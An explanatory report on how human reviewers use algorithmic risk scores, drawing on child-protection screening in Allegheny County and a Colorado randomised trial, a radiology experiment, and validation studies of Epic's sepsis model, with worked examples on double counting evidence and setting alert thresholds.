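# Decision support and information overload for human reviewers of algorithmic risk scores

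## Risk scores, their reviewers and information overload

A risk score is a number or band that gives a statistical model's estimate of how likely a specified bad outcome is in a case, such as a child entering foster care or a patient deteriorating. Agencies that use these scores commonly leave the decision to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees the score alongside everything else on file and has to decide how much weight to give it, usually with other cases waiting.

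Much of the evidence comes from child protection, and much of that from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, and its Department of Human Services' current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as still in use. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post by GroupLens, a computing laboratory at the University of Minnesota, sketches one decision there. A social worker reads a report in which the father has said he was using again, scrolls down and clicks a button. A red, yellow and green thermometer appears, showing the family at high risk, and the social worker decides to investigate.

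Before that click, a teacher or a relative phones the hotline, and a call screener writes down the allegation, checks it with the caller and adds anyone missing from the household. The screener then looks up the names in the county's data warehouse, which holds earlier child protection reports, jail stays, juvenile probation and use of mental health services. The screener runs the tool only after this search, and it returns a score from 1 (low risk) to 20 (high risk). The screener recommends screening the report in (sending it for investigation) or screening it out (closing it without investigation), and a supervisor makes the final decision.

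Reviewers have little time for each decision. The intake office makes more than 80 such decisions a day, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool in a total of an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes. The sample is small, but it gives an idea of the caseload, the number of cases a reviewer must handle in a given time.

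### From records to a band

Developers of a risk score first choose an outcome to predict that appears in the agency's own records. The Allegheny County model predicts whether a court will order the child removed from home within two years of the report. The county's public page describes the score more loosely as the likelihood that a child will experience harm, which is what the screeners care about.

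The developers then take past reports whose outcome they know and turn each into a row of variables, such as the child's age or the number of reports in the past year. For the tool's second version, described in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) started with 451 variables. They used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so sets many to zero. This left 126 variables with nonzero weights.

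For a new report, a model of this kind multiplies each variable by its weight and adds up the results. In the logistic form of the method, a formula then converts the sum *s* into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of −3 gives a probability of about 5 percent, and a sum of 0 gives 50 percent.

The reviewer generally works with a score from 1 to 20 instead of this probability. The developers rank children by predicted probability and divide the ranking into 20 equal groups, one for each score. The score therefore shows how a child ranks against other children, and the difference in risk between neighboring scores varies a good deal. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where a score of 1 corresponds to a removal risk below 0.5 percent, a score of 15 to 14 percent and a score of 20 to 48 percent. Risk rises more between scores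 15 and 20 than between 1 and 15. The Colorado screen shows the probability in a corner, but the workers there seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score.

When a report names several children, the tool scores each child, and the reviewer sees the highest score as the score for the whole report. A report that names four children therefore has four chances of a high score.

The risk scores leave out a good deal of information about a child's situation, some of which screeners know. The Colorado model has no access to the current allegation and relies mainly on the household's past contact with child protection. Allegheny's second version does use the allegation, but only as a category such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict". Screeners told Kawakami and colleagues about a high score that seemed to come mainly from a father's record, although the father was in jail and had no contact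 with the child. In another case the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, and the model had no data on the visit.

### Four measures on 1,000 invented reports

An agency that uses a risk score has to choose a threshold, the score at which it flags a case or proposes a default action. A flag is a notice that the case has reached the threshold. Hospitals call this notice an alert.

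The table below is invented. It has 1,000 reports with one child each. In 100 of them, the true cases, the outcome later occurs.

| Score | Reports | True cases | Other cases | Reports flagged if the threshold is the lowest score in the row | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 50% | 33% |
| 11–17 | 350 | 40 | 310 | 500 | 90% | 18% |
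| 1–10 | 500 | 10 | 490 | 1,000 | 100% | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. With the threshold at 18, the model flags 50 of the 100 true cases, so sensitivity is 50 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. At the same threshold, 50 of the 150 flagged cases are true cases, so positive predictive value is 33 percent. If the agency lowers the threshold to 11, the model flags 40 more true cases, and reviewers have 350 more reports to read, about nine for each additional true case.

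The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random other case, so it does not depend on any threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table's 100 true cases and 900 other cases form 90,000 pairs. The true case is in a higher row in 59,600 of them, and the two cases share a row in 22,300. If ties count half, the AUC is (59,600 + 11,150) / 90,000, or about 0.79. That is close to the 0.76 that both the Colorado model and Allegheny's second version reached. As the first two rows show, an AUC of this size is compatible with very different workloads, so a reviewer learns little from it about how often a flag will be right.

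For comparison, Vaithianathan and colleagues tested a flag for reports with a score above 17 and at least one child aged 16 or under. It covered about a quarter of reports. A little under half of the flagged reports ended in a removal, and they accounted for a little over half of all reports that did. The share of reports flagged is higher than the 15 percent share of children who score 18 or higher, presumably because one high-scoring child is enough to flag the whole report. The test used only reports that the county had investigated, and removals are probably more common among those than among all calls.

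### Information overload

Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners had access to the same kinds of records and a duty to review the relevant ones, but the county says they could not efficiently find, read and make sense of them all. Vaithianathan and colleagues add that screeners who had to distil a large volume of information quickly often based their decisions mainly on the allegation. The county reports that screeners screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. Risk here appears to be the model's own estimate, so the comparison is more direct evidence that the screeners and the model disagreed than that the screeners were wrong. Still, theories of information overload would predict that people rely on one salient item and leave most of the file unread.

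Information overload is the state in which further information makes a decision worse or slower because the reviewer cannot process it. The standard review of the idea is Eppler and Mengis's *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations* (2003), a working paper that became *The Concept of Information Overload* (2004). It covers 97 articles selected from accounting, marketing, information systems and organisation science, which define overload in several competing ways. In the classic definition, overload occurs when a task requires a person to process more information than they can. Some authors measure both the requirement and the capacity in time, so a file that a reviewer could process in an afternoon would overload one who has six minutes.

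The best-known claim in this literature is that decision quality first rises with the amount of information and then falls. Eppler and Mengis trace this "inverted u-curve" to work by Schroder, Driver and Streufert in 1967. Before the peak, each new item is useful to the decision maker. After it, people no longer use new information in the decision, and the load confuses them and makes it harder to set priorities and recall what they read earlier.

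Researchers have disputed the curve since the 1970s. Eppler and Mengis list three critical papers but still call the curve "finally confirmed", which seems somewhat strong for present purposes. The curve is schematic, and its horizontal axis has no unit, so it doesn't show whether a screener reaches the peak at five records or at fifty. Schroder and colleagues also held that capacity isn't fixed, because a fairly high load raises it up to a point. Other researchers cited in the review argue that novelty, ambiguity and complexity matter as well as volume, so two contradictory records may burden a reader more than ten that agree. Some study overload as a feeling of stress or confusion and measure it with interviews, but a reviewer can presumably feel overloaded and still decide well, or feel fine and miss things. The review also covers health care and psychology only briefly. Only the weaker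 claim that more information can hurt, particularly when time is short, carries over to risk scores.

A score could move a reviewer either way along such a curve. It reduces the information load if it replaces forty records that the reviewer would otherwise have to open, but adds to the load if the reviewer must still open them and also account for a score that does not fit them.

Cognitive load theory helps distinguish these situations. The educational psychologist John Sweller developed it in the 1980s to explain why students learn poorly from some teaching materials. People can hold only a few items in working memory at once, and the theory separates the sources of load on it. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself and grows with the number of elements a person must consider together. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, for instance when a diagram and its explanatory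 text are on different pages. For a reviewer, extraneous load is the mental effort spent finding and sorting information rather than making the judgement.

The Colorado teams that Grimon and Mills describe do both kinds of work in one meeting. About five people discuss a report while one of them looks up a data source and another types notes. Searching several systems for a family's earlier reports is mostly extraneous work. Judging whether a new allegation means that a troubled family has got worse is intrinsic, and no display will make it easy. Grimon and Mills suggest that a score helps when it replaces the search and frees workers to concentrate on the judgement. In practice the two kinds of work overlap, since a worker who searches old reports may find the detail that settles the case.

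### Following a score and departing from it

Over-reliance means following a score when it is wrong, and under-reliance means disregarding it when it is right. An override is a decision that goes against the score or its default action. When a report meets the conditions for Allegheny's high-risk protocol (currently a score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 in the household), the software sets the decision to screen in, and a supervisor who wants to screen it out must override that default. The workers who set aside the high score of the family with the jailed father and those who screened in the low-scoring family with the visiting relative also made overrides.

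It is harder to judge whether an override was a good one. In the invented table, two of every three flagged reports are not true cases, even though the model is working as its developers intended. A reviewer can tell which flags to override only if something in the file or the call sets those reports apart. If a supervisor screens out a report and nobody visits the family, the agency may never learn what a visit would have found.

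Complementarity means that a reviewer with the score decides better than either the reviewer or the model alone. Suppose the agency behind the table can investigate 150 reports. It would find 50 true cases by taking only those with scores of 18 to 20, while its reviewers would find 45 without the score. Given the score, the reviewers drop 30 of the flagged reports and replace them with 30 lower-scoring ones. If they lose 2 true cases and gain 12, they find 60, which is complementarity. If they lose 12 and gain 2, they find 40, fewer than either the model alone or the reviewers without the score. The number of overrides is the same in both cases, so an agency cannot use it to tell which outcome it has.

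### Reviewers elsewhere, and why agencies keep them

In a hospital, the reviewer is typically a nurse or doctor. They receive an alert when a patient's score for sepsis or sudden deterioration passes the threshold, and decide whether to go to the bedside, order tests or continue with other work. A judge ruling on pretrial release may see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Police officers use scores for the risk of repeat violence when deciding how much protection to offer a victim. Benefits staff receive claims that a model has flagged for possible fraud or error, and decide whether to ask for documents or stop a payment. Asylum caseworkers base their decisions on an interview and a long file, and their software may sort claims or condense the file instead of scoring the applicant.

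Human reviewers remain partly because the law requires them. European data protection law, for example, restricts decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing. Applying the law can also require a judgement that a score does not supply. Workers in the Colorado trial trained on two examples. In one, a child with no history in the system but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would tend to get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. In the other, a child with a long history would probably get a high score, but the agency should not investigate if what the caller describes does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

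Another reason agencies give is that the reviewer has information the model lacks. Allegheny County Department of Human Services says its tool complements human decisions at intake and does not replace them. The county also uses the score only at that stage. The investigator who visits the family and any later caseworkers never see it, so the people who decide whether to open a case or seek a child's removal do so without it.

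## Choosing what the model uses and what is left to the reviewer

A model's developers partly determine how much information the reviewer has that the model doesn't use. They can train the model on everything the agency holds about a case, including the current allegation, and aim for the most accurate score the data allow. Or they can restrict it to part of the file, such as the family's history with the agency, and leave the allegation to the reviewer.

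A broad score already reflects most of what the reviewer is about to read, so the reviewer mainly has to look for something the model got wrong or had no data on. A narrow score stands in for only one part of the file, so the reviewer still has to weigh the allegation and combine it with the score. This is more work but perhaps a clearer task.

Colorado's score is narrow partly because the text of new reports never reaches the state servers that run the model. Grimon and Mills also describe the limited inputs as a deliberate choice by the agency, which wanted workers to see that their own diligence and expertise still mattered. Their randomised trial of the tool is probably the best evidence on how a score of this kind affects children. The trial compared the narrow score only with no score, so it can show that a narrow score helps, but not that it helps more than a broader score that included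 the allegation would.

### The Colorado trial

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties. The analysis covers 4,681 children, 71 percent of whom came from families previously involved with child protection. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team deciding whether to investigate could see the score. For the rest, the same screen showed no score. Teams in both groups could look up nearly all the records that the model used, so the score gave them a summary and few new facts. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote one down in at least 73 percent of decisions where one was available.

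An agency finds abuse mainly where it looks, so its own records are a poor measure of which children came to harm. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records instead. Their harm index averages six standardised counts for each child: high-priority admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, deliberate injuries, and diagnosed maltreatment. Counting starts 30 days after the report, because an investigation can lead to a doctor's visit.

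The trial produced these results:

| Outcome | Change when teams had the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | down 0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury-related admissions | down 21% | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | down 60% | 0.004 |
| Children with any hospital visit | down 1% | not significant |
| Children investigated | no measurable change | not significant |

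The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The p-values for the harm index and for injuries are both close to that threshold. Children who entered foster care during the trial had a harm index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children, so the fall of 0.05 standard deviations is about a ninth of that gap.

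The pre-registration listed the hospital outcomes but not how they would be combined, and other ways of combining them give p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. The estimated fall in injuries has also changed from the 29 percent reported in earlier versions of the paper. The drop in the worst cases is the most striking result, but it was not pre-registered and amounts to a difference of about 20 children.

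A software error also overwrote some of the random assignments. The study dropped 238 children for this reason, and another 80 switched from the control group to the group with scores partway through. Under the extreme assumption that those 80 had no relevant hospital visits, the index still falls by 0.041, but the p-value rises to 0.10. Access to the score probably reduced harm somewhat, but the size of the reduction is quite uncertain.

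The effect on racial disparities is even less certain. Without the score, teams investigated Black children 19 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. When teams saw the score, most of this gap disappeared among children with below-median scores. However, only 170 of the children were Black, and the pre-registered analysis estimates the change too imprecisely to distinguish it from zero.

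### Better targeting without more investigations

In Colorado, teams with the risk score did not investigate a larger share of high-scoring children than teams without it, though one might expect a score to work that way. Both groups investigated the same share of children overall, and in both, the chance of an investigation barely rose with the score.

The current allegation often determines whether the law requires an investigation, regardless of the family's history. Many high-scoring children also already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little. Of the children with the highest score, 30 percent had been through an investigation in the previous year.

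Teams with the score seem instead to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Suppose two families both score 19. Investigators visited one in the spring, and the caller is repeating the complaint that led to that visit. Nobody has reported the other for three years, and the caller describes a new injury. The score doesn't distinguish these families, but a team that has their history and considers what has changed probably can.

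The main test of this idea uses the children whom teams screened out. Random assignment gave the two groups of children the same average risk before the decision. No investigator visited the children whom teams screened out, so if these children later came to less harm in one group, the teams there had presumably chosen safer children to screen out. The harm index of these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level.

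Other records support this finding. Investigators, who had not seen the score, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had used the tool, compared with 6 percent when it had not. Among children who scored 16 to 20, investigations also shifted towards those with more hospital visits for harm in the previous six months, even though the teams could not see hospital records.

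The pattern is easiest to see among children with a score of 20 whom teams decided not to investigate. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it (p = 0.07 for the difference). With the tool, teams investigated about the same share of children with this score as before, but missed fewer of the ones who ended up in hospital.

### The explanation from freed attention

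Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by freeing teams from adding up a family's history. If so, it should help most when there is a lot of history to sort through.

The study used three measures of a report's complexity: whether the notes contained a word such as "unclear" or "unknown", whether the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, and whether the child had been to hospital for a relevant reason in the previous 180 days. By each measure, nearly all of the reduction in harm came from the complex reports. The harm index fell by about 0.1 standard deviations where the notes showed uncertainty or the discussion was long, and by about 0.3 for children with a recent hospital visit, while the effect for simpler reports was close to zero.

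This fits the explanation, but also fits others. Children in complex reports came to more harm in the control group too, and those with a recent hospital visit had an index 0.55 standard deviations higher than those without. A child who was unlikely to need a hospital cannot gain much from a better decision, so any improvement in targeting, whatever its cause, would show up mainly in the complex reports.

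The teams' discussion notes provide more direct but only suggestive evidence. When the score was available, mentions of siblings or custody rose 4.1 percentage points from 59 percent (p = 0.059), and words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose 4.3 points from 65 percent (p = 0.039). But the tool lists a score for every child on the report, which could lead a team to mention siblings without thinking harder about them. The list of time words also includes "past" and an abbreviation for "history", which people would naturally use when discussing a score based on past reports.

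Discussions with the score lasted about as long as those without it. Teams may have spent the time they saved on harder questions, or the score may have saved them no time. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they include the length of whole discussions but not the time spent searching for records.

Some evidence counts against the simpler explanation that the score acted as a reminder, and that any number, whether a 4 or a 17, might have prompted a team to consider the family's history. Teams in both groups opened the tool and wrote down either the score or its absence, so checking cannot account for the difference. The increase in time words also occurred mainly for children with middling or high scores, who had more history to discuss.

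For 11 percent of the children in the group with the tool, workers looked for a score and found none. Harm did not fall for these children, but the estimate is too imprecise to conclude much from it. Grimon and Mills accept that they cannot rule out a reminder effect. If a reminder is enough, a line giving the number of earlier reports might work as well as a model and would cost much less.

### Teams with the score compared with the score alone

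The trial results so far concern what the score added to the workers' decisions. Measuring the workers' own contribution would ideally involve letting the model decide some cases alone, but state law prohibited this. Grimon and Mills instead worked out what would have happened under a rule that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, which keeps the number of investigations the same.

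The researchers applied the rule to the control group, where workers had decided without the score. When the rule and the workers agreed, the outcome was in the records. When workers had investigated and the rule would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This favours the rule, since some of those visits presumably helped. When the rule would have investigated and the workers had not, the researchers tried a range of values for how much a visit would have helped.

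Even on these generous terms, the rule beat the teams that had the score only if a visit reduced harm by more than a full standard deviation. That would be a very large benefit, more than twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. For smaller benefits, the estimates favour the teams, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The paper's conclusion that the comparison confirms complementarity therefore seems too strong. There is better evidence that the score helped the workers than that workers with the score outperformed the rule.

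The rule would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose to investigate on their own. The study found no sign that these children would have come to less harm under the rule than they did when teams used the score.

The paper also considers a smaller step, in which teams keep the decision but must investigate children above some high score. It estimates that this would have achieved little in Colorado. Teams that had the score were already investigating most of the high-scoring children who later came to harm, and the high-scoring children they did not investigate fared about as well as the average child.

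### X-rays and clinical history

A Colorado team always had the allegation, so the trial cannot show how much that information contributed. An experiment in radiology comes closer to measuring this, because it varied the model's output separately from the information the model lacked. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past chest X-ray cases. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw a model's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

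The model used only the X-ray, since privacy rules and logistics make clinical histories hard to collect for training. Colorado's model is also narrow, for similar reasons.

Clinical history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but the model's predictions did not, even though the model alone was more accurate than 78 percent of them. The radiologists did move their estimates towards its predictions. The predictions improved accuracy when the model was confident and reduced it when the model was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and hurt those who were confident.

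The experiment measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. Those radiologists had also read the clinical history, so some of its apparent value may come from participants reading the same notes as they did.

Additional information can make a reviewer's decisions worse, even though the reviewer could ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues trace this problem to two errors. The radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray. In the researchers' mathematical model, a reviewer who only underweights the predictions still benefits from them, but one who overlooks the overlap can do worse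 than without them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The overlap matters for any agency whose reviewers see both a score and the records behind it. Suppose 5 percent of reports of a certain kind are true cases, which is odds of 1 to 19. A worker opens the file and finds three earlier reports about the family. Such a history is four times as common among true cases as among the others, so it has a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17 percent.

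The worker then opens the tool and sees a score that is high only because of the same three reports. The score adds nothing to what the worker has already read, so the right answer is still 17 percent. A worker who treats the score as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 19, or 46 percent.

Counting the same evidence twice can also make the risk look too low. If a quiet history has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, it should lower the probability from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. A worker who counts the quiet history again through a low score arrives at 0.3 percent, and may then give too little thought to a worrying allegation.

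In practice double counting and underweighting can occur together. Agarwal and colleagues describe a reviewer's estimate with an equation in which *b* and *d* are weights:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the score) + *d* × log(odds before seeing the score)

A reviewer who reasons correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for what they already know. In the example that ratio is 1, because the worker has read the three reports. A worker who wrongly uses 4 but gives the score only half weight (*b* = 0.5) multiplies the odds by 2 and gets 8 to 19, or 30 percent, which is still far above the correct 17 percent. If the score instead reflects something the worker has not read, such as jail records, and the likelihood ratio is again 4, the correct answer is 46 percent. Giving the score half weight still produces 30 percent, which is now too low. A general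 instruction to trust the score more, or less, would improve one of these estimates and make the other worse.

This is perhaps the best argument for a narrow score. A broad score overlaps with everything the reviewer reads, including the allegation, and it is very hard to tell how much of a given score the allegation explains. A narrow score overlaps mainly with the history. A worker who knows this can use the score as a summary of the history and treat the allegation as further evidence. If the allegation has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds become 12 to 19, a probability of 39 percent.

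Some overlap remains. A worker who reads the old reports as well as the score faces the same problem as before. Allegations are also related to history, for instance when the same neighbour makes the same complaint every few months.

Telling reviewers what the model uses may not be enough, either. Agarwal and colleagues explained to the radiologists that the model saw only the X-ray, showed them 50 example cases and required them to pass a comprehension test. The radiologists still treated its predictions as independent of their own reading. The Colorado workers also knew what their model used, and they appear to have done better with it. One possible reason is that a radiologist has to read the X-ray anyway, whereas a Colorado team could use the score in place of some of its search through old reports. But the settings differ in many other ways, such as that the Colorado workers decided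 in teams while the radiologists worked alone.

There is evidence of underweighting beyond this experiment, although some of it uses the same data. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which people also gave AI recommendations too little weight when updating their beliefs. Its reanalysis of the radiologists' data also suggests underweighting.

Underweighting may fade with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the tool's positive results at first and 12 percent by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The lower rejection rate could mean that radiologists were learning how much weight the tool deserves, or that they were starting to rely on it too much.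 It does not show whether they had stopped counting the same evidence twice.

### What withheld inputs cost

The first argument for a broad model is that a well-built model generally ranks cases more accurately when it has more facts that help predict the outcome. Colorado's score has the least information about the 29 percent of children whose families had no history with the agency, and for them the allegation is probably the most informative item on file.

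In the example above, a broad model could also produce the 39 percent figure by itself, and it would do so the same way every time. A worker has to make a rough judgment of the allegation's strength in a few minutes. Leaving the allegation's strength out of the model does no harm if workers judge it as well as the model would, but it harms children if workers judge it badly.

In the radiology experiment, clinical history was useful to the radiologists partly because the model did not have it. That is a reason to keep a human reviewer, but it is equally a reason to find a way around the obstacles that privacy rules create and train the model on clinical history too.

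In child protection, a narrow model may lose little accuracy. Grimon and Mills report that the Colorado model did slightly better than Allegheny's, which used more kinds of data. They cite an AUC of 0.72 for Allegheny from an internal county report, while Vaithianathan and colleagues give 0.76 for the second version of Allegheny's model, the same AUC as Colorado's. On either figure, Allegheny's additional data did not make its model more accurate than Colorado's. However, the Colorado developers trained their model on about 500,000 records from the whole state, far more than one county could supply, and the larger sample may have made up for the missing variables.

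There is room for better targeting in principle. Grimon and Mills calculated the effect of using perfect foresight to investigate the 30 percent of children who went on to suffer the most harm. This would have done better than the teams that had the score, provided that a visit reduces harm by more than half a standard deviation. No model could come close to perfect foresight, but Grimon and Mills take the result as a sign that a model with richer data might do better than their teams did.

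They advise leaving some inputs to the reviewer as long as the model keeps its predictive accuracy. An agency could check this condition before deployment by training one version of the model with those inputs and one without them on the same past cases, then comparing their accuracy. If the version with the inputs is much more accurate, the argument about double counting has to be much stronger to justify leaving them out.

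The developers' choice of which inputs to leave out also matters. Before Allegheny had its tool, screeners who were short of time tended to decide mainly on the allegation and neglect the history. A model that summarises the history gives these screeners information they would otherwise miss. A model that summarised the allegation and left the history to the screener would have equally narrow inputs but would probably be much less useful.

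### When people and models do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, so the AI system usually helped people without bringing them up to its own level.

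Results varied widely around the averages. Combining people with an AI system tended to reduce performance on tasks where people made decisions and improve it on tasks where they created something, such as a text. The combination usually fell short of the system alone when the system was better than the people, but usually beat both when the people were better. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the system is wrong.

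Later work has added more qualifications than new data. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no average loss or gain. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a narrative review that does not pool the experiments again, gives an example of a loss in which people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI system alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent.

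Whether that example counts as a failure depends on what the agency could do instead. If it could let the system decide, the human reviewers lower the result by 4 percentage points. If the law requires a human decision, the realistic alternative is people working alone, and the system raises the result by 14 points.

Adding data to a model can improve an agency's decisions while making the combination of reviewers and system look worse on the measure that Vaccaro and colleagues use. Suppose the new data raise the system's accuracy from 73 to 80 percent and the combination's from 69 to 72. The combination now trails the system by 8 points instead of 4. Conversely, developers could produce complementarity by weakening the model until the reviewers outperform it. An agency that has to keep its reviewers should therefore compare narrow and broad scores by the decisions that reviewers make with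 each.

Very little research divides the work between the model and the reviewer. In most of the decision experiments in the meta-analysis, the person and the AI system each judged the whole case, and the person then made the final choice. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned different parts of the task to each in advance. That arrangement is the closest to giving the model a family's history and leaving the allegation to the worker.

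## Setting how many cases are flagged

An agency with a working score has to decide how many cases its reviewers will look at. The right number depends on how harmful missed cases and false flags are, and on how many flagged cases the reviewers can handle.

### Costs and capacity

Let *M* be the harm that flagging a true case would prevent, and *F* the cost of flagging a case that turns out not to be one. If a case has probability *p* of being a true case, flagging it is worthwhile when

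p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If missing a case is as bad as 19 false flags, the agency should flag every case with a probability above 5 percent. If reviewers can prevent the harm in only a third of the true cases they see, *M* shrinks to a third and the cut-off rises to about 14 percent. *F* is small if a flag leads a screener to spend six minutes reading a file, and much larger if it leads an investigator to visit a family that has done nothing wrong.

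The rule concerns the cases near the threshold, which are less likely to be true cases than the average flagged case. In the invented table of 1,000 reports, lowering the threshold from 18 to 11 adds 40 true cases and 310 other reports to those flagged. The change is worthwhile only if one missed case is worse than about eight false flags (310 / 40). Positive predictive value at the lower threshold is 18 percent, but only 11 percent of the added reports are true cases, so an agency that looked only at the overall figure would overestimate the benefit of the change.

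A threshold that looks right on costs can still do harm if it flags more cases than reviewers can read. Suppose the agency sets the threshold at 11, which flags 500 reports, but its reviewers have time to read only 150. If they read reports in order of arrival, they can expect to reach 27 true cases. With the threshold at 18, they would read the 150 highest-scoring reports and could expect to reach 50 true cases.

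An agency in this position should raise the threshold until its reviewers can read every flagged case. The gap between that threshold and the one its costs imply roughly measures what more staff would be worth, which here is 40 more true cases for 350 more reviews. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that organizations often use predictions to ration a scarce service, when adding to the service might do more for their goals than changing who receives it.

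### Fixed thresholds, ranked lists and tiers

With a fixed threshold, the workload varies with the number of cases. Suppose the office in the invented example receives 100 reports on an average day and can read 15 of them closely. A threshold of 18 flags about 15 reports on an average day, 21 on a day with 140 reports and 9 on a day with 60. Reviewers fall behind on the busy day and have spare time on the quiet one.

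A ranked list cut at daily capacity gives them the 15 highest-scoring reports every day. But the score needed to get onto the list changes daily, so a family may get a close look on Tuesday that it would not have got on Monday. That could be hard to defend in court. The office also can't rank the day's cases until they are all in. A list probably suits checks on benefit claims, which can wait overnight, better than a hospital ward, where a patient can deteriorate within hours.

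Tiers attach different responses to different scores, as in Allegheny's high-risk protocol, which has a default decision for the highest scores. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a hospital programme in which people review cases in stages instead. Remote nurses read the records of high-risk patients and pass their findings to a rapid-response team at the hospital. A false flag then mostly takes up a nurse's reading time, so the programme can use a lower threshold than one that sends every alert to the bedside.

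### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it throughout the stay.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 6.6 percent. With the threshold at 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 percent). It therefore caught 843. Per 1,000 stays, with rounding, this gives:

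| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |

About one alert in eight was correct. Even this figure overstates the model's usefulness, because clinicians had often started treatment in time anyway. Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, which is about 5 per 1,000 hospital stays, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

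The table also counts each patient once. If clinicians instead re-examined patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis developing within the next four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic replied that the hospital had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. The reply is not very convincing. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic itself suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the model was already missing twice as many as it caught.

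The effect of raising the threshold can be roughly estimated by assuming that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the results at a threshold of 6. Raising the threshold enough to halve false alerts, from 159 to about 80 per 1,000 stays, would cut true alerts from 22 to about 13. Missed cases would rise from 44 to about 53, while positive predictive value would rise only from 12 to 14 percent. The model's AUC was 0.63, so it ranked patients too poorly for any threshold to work well.

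At the same hospital, Kamran and colleagues found that using treatments such as antibiotics as inputs to the model was also a problem, because a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by starting treatment. Across 77,582 hospital stays, the AUC was 0.62 for scores recorded before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers kept only scores from before the first sign of treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and sensitivity fell from 38 to 20 percent.

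The same threshold can also produce very different workloads. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found alerts in 4.9 percent of visits to two county emergency departments at a threshold of 6, compared with 18 percent of hospital stays in Michigan. Some hospitals adjusted for this. Aquino, in the magazine CAP Today, describes one that used a threshold of 6 in its emergency department and 8 on its wards.

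### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible kind of model, an ensemble of decision trees, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

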